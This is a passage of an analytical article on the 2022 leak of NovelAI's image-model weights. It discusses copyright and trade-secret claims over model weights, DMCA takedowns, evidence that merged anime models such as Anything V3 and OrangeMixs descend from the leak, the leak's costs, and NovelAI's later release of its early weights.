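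Anlatan could have sent notices to websites that listed the torrent and to search engines that linked to them. But a listing is only a short piece of text that anyone could have reposted elsewhere. The company could also have sued people for sharing the files, since a torrent reveals each participant's internet address to the others. Identifying them would have required court orders against internet providers in several countries, and by then other people would have had the files.

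Meta had a similar problem in early 2023, when someone shared a torrent of LLaMA, a family of language models whose weights Meta had given only to approved researchers. Hugging Face lists a notice from Meta about the leak dated 6 March. Anthropic leaked the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, but no model weights on 31 March 2026, when it accidentally published a file from which anyone could reconstruct the code. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that GitHub disabled the whole network of over 8,100 repositories because it contained more than 100 and Anthropic had said that most copies infringed as much as the original. People who kept the code still needed Anthropic's servers to use its models, whereas people with NovelAI's or Meta's weights could run the models themselves.

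### Whether copyright protects weights

Anlatan told GitHub under penalty of perjury that it owned the copyright in the material it wanted removed. That was probably true of the server code, which its programmers had written, but it is much less clear that anyone can own a copyright in a model's weights.

US copyright protects original expression by a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed the human authorship requirement in March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a picture whose owner had named a machine as its only author. Nobody at Anlatan chose the individual weights, because the training program set them all. Copyright also does not cover how a thing works. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* says that even in code, copyright protects the expressive elements and not the functional ones. It is hard to identify anything expressive in a weight, because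 nobody reads it and it matters only for its effect on the output.

The best argument for protection is that people made creative choices before and during the training. Anlatan's staff chose the pictures and settings, and presumably decided which training runs to keep. US law can protect an original selection of material even if the items themselves are free to use. It also defines a computer program to include instructions that a computer uses indirectly, which might describe weights. *Thaler* did not decide how much human involvement is enough when a person works with a machine.

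This argument seems weaker, because copyright in a selection protects the selection itself, and nobody can recover the list of 5.3 million training pictures from the weights. Anlatan had also started from Stability AI's weights, so even if weights qualified for copyright, it would have owned only what it had added.

Trade-secret law fits better because it doesn't require an author. In the United States, it protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, provided the owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. NovelAI's weights were valuable for that reason, and a company can have taken reasonable steps even if someone breaks in. The law also applies to people who pass on a secret when they know, or should know, that it was stolen, so it would have covered many of the people sharing files openly described as a leak.

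A trade secret loses its protection once it becomes generally known, even through theft. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court lifted an order against a man who had republished a program for decrypting DVDs, because the program had already spread so widely online that its contents were probably no longer secret. Anlatan would have had a strong claim against the intruder, whom it apparently could not identify, and a weaker one against people who found the files months later.

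Trade-secret law also has no equivalent of the takedown notice. This probably explains why Anlatan relied on copyright for its checkpoints, despite doubts about whether model weights qualified for it. Google and GitHub already had forms for copyright complaints, and neither had to resolve those doubts.

A user who thought the files did not qualify for copyright protection could have sent a counter-notice. The host would then normally have restored them after 10 to 14 working days unless Anlatan sued. But the DMCA requires the user to give a name and address and accept the authority of a US court, which few people sharing stolen files would want to do.

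Some critics thought Anlatan had no right to complain. In the thread about Anything V3, someone asked whether NovelAI had also stolen art to train its model, and whether that was piracy too. One answer is that the law treats the two acts differently. Breaking into a private repository is illegal regardless of what it contains, but fair use may protect the training in the United States, and Nieman Lab called Japan's exception for machine learning a "liability shield" for services like NovelAI.

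That is a good reply to the claim that NovelAI and the intruder did the same thing, but it doesn't address the artists' objection, which was about consent. Anlatan's legal position was also awkward. If it argued that the weights were expressive because they captured so much of the pictures, it would strengthen the artists' claim that the weights were an unlicensed copy.

### The models said to descend from the leak

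Anything V3, an anime model that appeared within weeks of the breach, is the one that people most often describe as a descendant of NovelAI's. Such models are easy to make because merging requires no training pictures and very little computing. Two models built from the same version of Stable Diffusion have matching sets of weights, so a program can simply average them:

*W* = (1 − *α*)*A* + *αB*.

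Here *A* and *B* are the original models' weights, and *α* is the share taken from *B*. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in Stable Diffusion, 0.58 in NovelAI's model and 0.46 in another anime model. An equal merge gives 0.52, which keeps half of each model's change from Stable Diffusion. If someone later merges the result equally with a third model, a quarter of NovelAI's change remains. The leaked weights could therefore be present, in smaller and smaller proportions, in models whose makers had never downloaded them.

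The accuser in the Anything V3 thread offered three kinds of evidence. Anlatan's notices to Google are irrelevant because they do not name the model. The thread's title also refers to comparison pictures from the "Hello Asuka" test, named after the character in the volunteers' earlier tests. A merged model should not match NovelAI's pictures exactly, so the test could show only a rough resemblance, which is weak evidence.

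The accuser also wrote that the publisher had "confessed to copyright infringement" and linked to a discussion on GitHub. A maker's own statement that NovelAI's weights went into the model would be strong evidence, but a hostile summary of one is much weaker, and the publisher may have admitted something narrower. One user in the thread mocked the accuser for raising the issue half a year late.

The case against OrangeMixs, a collection of merged anime models by WarriorMama777, is more specific. In the title of a complaint on Hugging Face, githubLEAKnovelai alleged that the merge's recipe, which lists the models used and their proportions, included a leaked NovelAI file. If WarriorMama777 published such a recipe, that would amount to admitting that the merge used the file.

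It would still matter how the recipe used the file. Besides averaging, people merge models by adding a difference:

*W* = *A* + *α*(*B* − *C*).

If *B* is a fine-tuned version of *C*, subtracting *C* from *B* leaves what *B* learned in that fine-tuning, and the merge adds this to *A*. A recipe might include NovelAI's model as *C* only to subtract its influence. The maker would still have used the leaked file, but the finished model might contain little of it.

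crackedNovelailLEAKmodel made a similar accusation against Anything V4.0, again in the title of a complaint. Both this user and githubLEAKnovelai misspelled the company's name as "Analatan" and ended with the same accusation about the licence, so they were probably one person, or one copied the other. Another account, ryuuusyutumodelleaked, in *商用利用不可能 no commercial use*, cited the Google notice against OrangeMixs. WarriorMama777 closed that discussion, which is weak evidence of anything, since many people would close a complaint they regarded as spam. The accusations seem to come from a small campaign, and their number adds little to their credibility.

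Comparing weights could test whether a model descends from NovelAI's. Subtracting Stable Diffusion's weights from those of NovelAI's model and the suspected descendant leaves only what changed in each. If the descendant contains a share of NovelAI's model, the two sets of changes should correlate across hundreds of millions of numbers. Anime models trained independently from the same base might also correlate slightly, so the test needs some of those for comparison. A clearly stronger correlation than theirs would be strong evidence of shared ancestry, but it could not show whether a maker used the leaked file directly or merged a model that already contained it.

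Until 2024, anyone running this test would have needed the stolen files. Anlatan has since published the weights of the same models, so researchers can now run it lawfully. A model from 2022 or 2023 predates that release, so if it contains NovelAI's weights, they must have come from the leak, directly or through another model, unless Anlatan had privately given them to someone.

### How much the leak was used and what it cost

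Nobody can count the people who ran the leaked model, because it could run on a home computer without sending usage data to anyone. People copied one repository 23 times within eight weeks of the breach, which shows that interest went well beyond a few enthusiasts but not how many of them generated images.

A Chinese prompt guide is another sign of home use. Its bracket syntax, which adjusts the emphasis on particular words, worked only in the web UI, so the guide's readers were presumably running a model themselves or using someone else's copy of the program. But the web UI could run many models, so the brackets don't show which one they had.

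NovelAI reported that its users made 30 million images in the service's first ten days. At about one US cent each, those images would have been worth roughly $300,000 at most, and probably much less because some subscribers did not pay per image. Demand for the paid service was therefore high even though the files were available for most of that time, but the figure does not show how many more images NovelAI would have sold without the leak.

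The Guangzhou researchers' study of a Chinese art platform is more informative about artists. Zhang and colleagues found that average prices fell and the number of orders rose after the leak, and they attributed both changes to it. But NovelAI had opened its paid generator only three days earlier, and weekly data can hardly separate the two effects. The free model probably reached far more people in China than a US subscription did, so their explanation is plausible. They measured the effect on the art market, not on Anlatan's revenue.

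Anlatan seems to have recovered, if it suffered much at all. By March 2023 it was among the first companies with access to Nvidia's H100 processors, according to insideHPC's *CoreWeave Announces NovelAI among First with NVIDIA HGX H100 GPUs Online* (2023), a press release from Anlatan's computing supplier. A company in serious financial trouble would probably not have had early access to expensive new hardware. In June 2026 NovelAI (2026) celebrated its fifth anniversary with a contest. Still, a business can grow while losing customers it would otherwise have had, and neither event shows how many Anlatan lost.

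### NovelAI's later models and the release of its early weights

NovelAI also reduced the leak's importance by replacing the model. The second anime version used the same basic technology but raised the default portrait size from 512 × 768 to 832 × 1,216 pixels, more than two and a half times the area. The third was built on SDXL, a later Stability AI model. NovelAI trained the fourth from scratch instead of starting from a public model. The fifth, which it lists as its latest, is twice the size of version 4.5 and can draw up to 22 distinct characters in one picture.

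A theft of the current model's weights would harm the company more than the 2022 theft did, because the current model has no free counterpart. The fifth version is the first for which NovelAI limits free pictures for subscribers on its highest tier. This suggests it is more expensive to run. If it is also larger, it would generally be harder to run on a home computer.

NovelAI has released the retired Full model, and its release page describes the weights as available "for research and personal use". The release was probably in August 2024, nearly two years after the breach, since the page's licence file dates from 20 August and TheFresh (2024), in *Update README.md*, proposed a correction to the page on 11 September 2024. NovelAI has also published the weights of Curated, the second anime version and the early model for animal characters.

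The release of Full is smaller than the leak. It leaves out the hypernetworks and server code and contains only the U-net and image decoder, so users must take the model's other parts from Stable Diffusion 1.4. NovelAI applied two licences at once. CreativeML Open RAIL-M, which Stability AI used for Stable Diffusion, allows commercial use but forbids a list of harmful uses. The second, a Creative Commons licence, requires credit, forbids commercial use and requires anyone who publishes an adapted version to offer it on the same terms.

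Because both licenses apply, people may use the weights for free but may not sell access to them. This could also affect old merged models. The Hugging Face page for Anything V4.0 lists only CreativeML Open RAIL-M, so it appears to permit commercial use. If that model contains NovelAI's weights, its publisher had no authority to give that permission for Anlatan. But the restriction rests on copyright, so Anlatan might first have to persuade a court that weights can be copyrighted.
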